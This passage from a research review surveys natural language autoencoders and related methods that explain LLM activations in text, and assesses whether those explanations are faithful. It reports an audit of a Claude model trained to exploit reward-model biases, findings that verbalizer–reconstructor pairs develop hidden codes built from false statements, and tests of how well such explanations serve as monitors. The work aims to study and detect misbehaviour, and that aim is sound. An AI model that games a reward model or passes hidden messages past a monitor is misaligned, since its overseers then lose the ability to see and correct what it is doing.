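Another experiment shows how shared knowledge can look like self-knowledge. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, and trained models to predict whether and how its answer would change without the hint. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama and 8.9% for untrained Qwen. The trained copy started with the same weights as the original Qwen, so it could in effect answer each question itself with and without the hint. The copy is a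 useful predictor, but its accuracy doesn't show that it can read an activation.

### Rebuilding the activation from the text

A direct way to connect an explanation to its vector is to turn the explanation back into a vector and compare the two. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two modified copies of the target model to do this. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation a few short passages long. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces a vector. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

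Training starts with summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild it more accurately. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, reports that the explanations are uninformative at first and improve as reconstruction improves.

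The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models had FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8. The method scales vectors to length 1 before comparing them, so the squared error is 2 − 2cos and depends only on their cosine similarity. Unlike self-similarity, this cosine depends on what the explanation says, so replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" can change it.

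To choose the verbalizer's insertion scale for NLAs on open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train briefly at several scales, once with the correct summary for each activation and once with randomised summaries. They pick the scale where using correct summaries instead of randomised ones reduces the final loss the most. With randomised summaries, the model can learn the general style but can't use the vector to predict the content, so the gap in loss estimates how much the vector contributes. First-token entropy and self-similarity don't include this comparison. The best scale was usually close to the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer.

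### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. The text could still describe the activation wrongly. For example, if the verbalizer wrote "a letter from a sailor" for every text about tax, the reconstructor could learn to turn "sailor" into the activation for tax.

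Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French or shuffling their paragraphs. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly, so the information depends little on exact wording or order. In early runs that skipped the summaries, however, some explanations became garbled while the FVE rose. The test also can't catch a detail like the sailor, which a French translation would still mention.

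In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this kind in small models trained on template stories and marketplace listings, where the true content of every activation is known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements. When Dingeto used a reconstructor that had not been trained on the pair's explanations, the share of coded statements that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. This swap is a better test than paraphrasing because the new reconstructor hasn't learned the pair's private meanings.

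Dingeto also examined a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, using a score that compares each reconstruction with mismatched activations:

score = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here cos is the similarity to the correct activation, and the floor is the average similarity to activations from other texts. A cosine of 0.92 with a floor of 0.60 gives a score of 0.80. The released NLA scored 0.84. Dingeto then changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, such as a different date, and rebuilt the activation. The change lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of 1,517 claims.

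That figure is a lower bound, because in a control the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But linear classifiers recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the general subject. If most specific facts aren't in the activation, the verbalizer has to guess them from the subject.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a similar pattern when it used an NLA's own reconstructor to choose between explanations. This method picked the correct activation's explanation over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hard to distinguish from chance.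 The study assumes that the original explanation was true. If the original claim was also false, there was no correct choice, so 60.2% may somewhat understate the method's real ability.

### Errors that Anthropic reports

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA explanations make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and that this rate stays roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improves. For a text on Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle the text didn't mention. Claims about themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable, so the researchers advise reading for repeated themes.

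On average, deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was so noisy that it was only a weak check on any single claim.

All of these checks concern the input text, which a reader can look up. Claims about what the model intends or suspects would make an NLA most useful, but they are harder to verify. The summaries used at the start of training may also affect these claims, because the researchers prompted Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

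One of their audits shows why it is hard to tell where such claims come from. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in a reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of these biases. The study's name sometimes appeared in the NLA explanations, although it was never in the NLA's own training texts. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so the name could have come from the verbalizer's weights instead of the activation.

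Some evidence suggests that the explanation comes from the activation. NLAs trained at a later layer of the same model mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. Knowledge in the weights alone should be available at either layer. A more direct test would be to give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If the verbalizer still named the study, the name would not have come from the activation.

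The researchers also tested explanations by editing them. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and steered the model with the difference. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. Šekrst and Geld object that the difference vector carries the meaning of the edit, so the model may respond to it as it would to a new instruction. The experiment shows that the reconstructor can produce effective vectors, but it is weaker evidence that the original explanation described the model's state correctly.

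### Reducing invented details

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce false claims by using separate models to read an activation and to answer questions about it. The first model reconstructs the source text from the activation without seeing any question, and the second answers using only that reconstruction, so a reader can inspect the text behind each answer. Preference training then favours reconstructions that preserve the general meaning, the details, and the names and numbers.

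They tested the method on 250 one-sentence clinical summaries of a kind absent from its training. Three earlier methods, all trained to answer questions directly, invented a patient name in 87% to 99% of cases. The new method invented one in 10%. It gave the correct name in only 3%, compared with 1% to 9% for the others, so most of the improvement comes from leaving names out. The earlier methods had to answer a direct question about the name, which makes guessing more likely.

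A baseline with no context at all shows how much of a score guessing can explain.

| Method | Request intent | Patient's sex | Patient's age, within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Earlier methods | 0.54–0.66 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.32–0.39 |
| New method, before preference training | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| New method, after preference training | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

The first column comes from a separate set of harmful requests, where the new method was best at recovering what the user wanted. After preference training, it identified the patient's sex no more accurately than with no context, although the activations clearly contained that information. Preference training also made the reconstructions more repetitive. The share in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28.4%.

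### Controls for separating the sources

The simplest control withholds the information that the explaining model is supposed to use. Zhao and colleagues do this for questions with a no-context baseline, and Pepper and colleagues do it for feature descriptions with a vector of zeros. A stricter control would use random vectors at the same scale as the real ones. If the explanations were equally specific and confident, specificity and confidence could not show whether the model had read a feature. The researchers in the reward experiment used random vectors for steering, not as something to explain.

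Swapping vectors between features tests whether the explanation depends on the vector. The prompt and the explaining model stay the same, so a description that doesn't change after the swap probably came from one of them. Dingeto's floor and Denamganaï's 320 comparisons apply the same idea to reconstruction. They show that explanations contain information specific to their activation, but activations from unrelated texts are easy to tell apart. For SAE features, a harder test would swap the vectors of features with similar directions.

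Having a different model explain the same vector changes the background knowledge available to the explainer. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations with LIT, average accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.08. The drop could mean that Llama had relied on its own knowledge to answer, or that Ministral failed to read the vectors. Zhao and colleagues' result is more informative because the different explainer succeeded. After preference training, their smaller Qwen3-4B model recovered the content of texts from Llama activations slightly better than Llama did, scoring 0.624 to Llama's 0.608. Before that training, Llama led by 0.458 to 0.389. A model's advantage in explaining its own activations may therefore depend on how much training the other model gets, at least for recovering text.

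Researchers can also look for tasks where the activations help more than the text does. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blog author's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 prompt wordings, Qwen did better reading NLA explanations of a few activations than reading the text itself. Li and colleagues didn't find this kind of improvement. But the verbalizer had extra training in describing texts, which may have made it better at such judgments. Giving Qwen similar training on the texts themselves would test this.

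Steering with a concept that was never in the text gives cleaner evidence, because the text can't account for an explanation that mentions it. Bazzani and Mossing steered Qwen at layer 12 with vectors for 58 concepts and checked whether the NLA's explanations mentioned those concepts. The NLA had trained on layer-24 activations, but it named the concepts more reliably from activations at layers 12 and 18.

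In the same experiment, rewarding claims that a judge could verify and penalising false ones made the explanations more accurate about the text but less likely to mention the injected concepts. This is probably because injected concepts look made up to a judge who sees only the text, so the training may discourage the verbalizer from reporting what only the vector contains.
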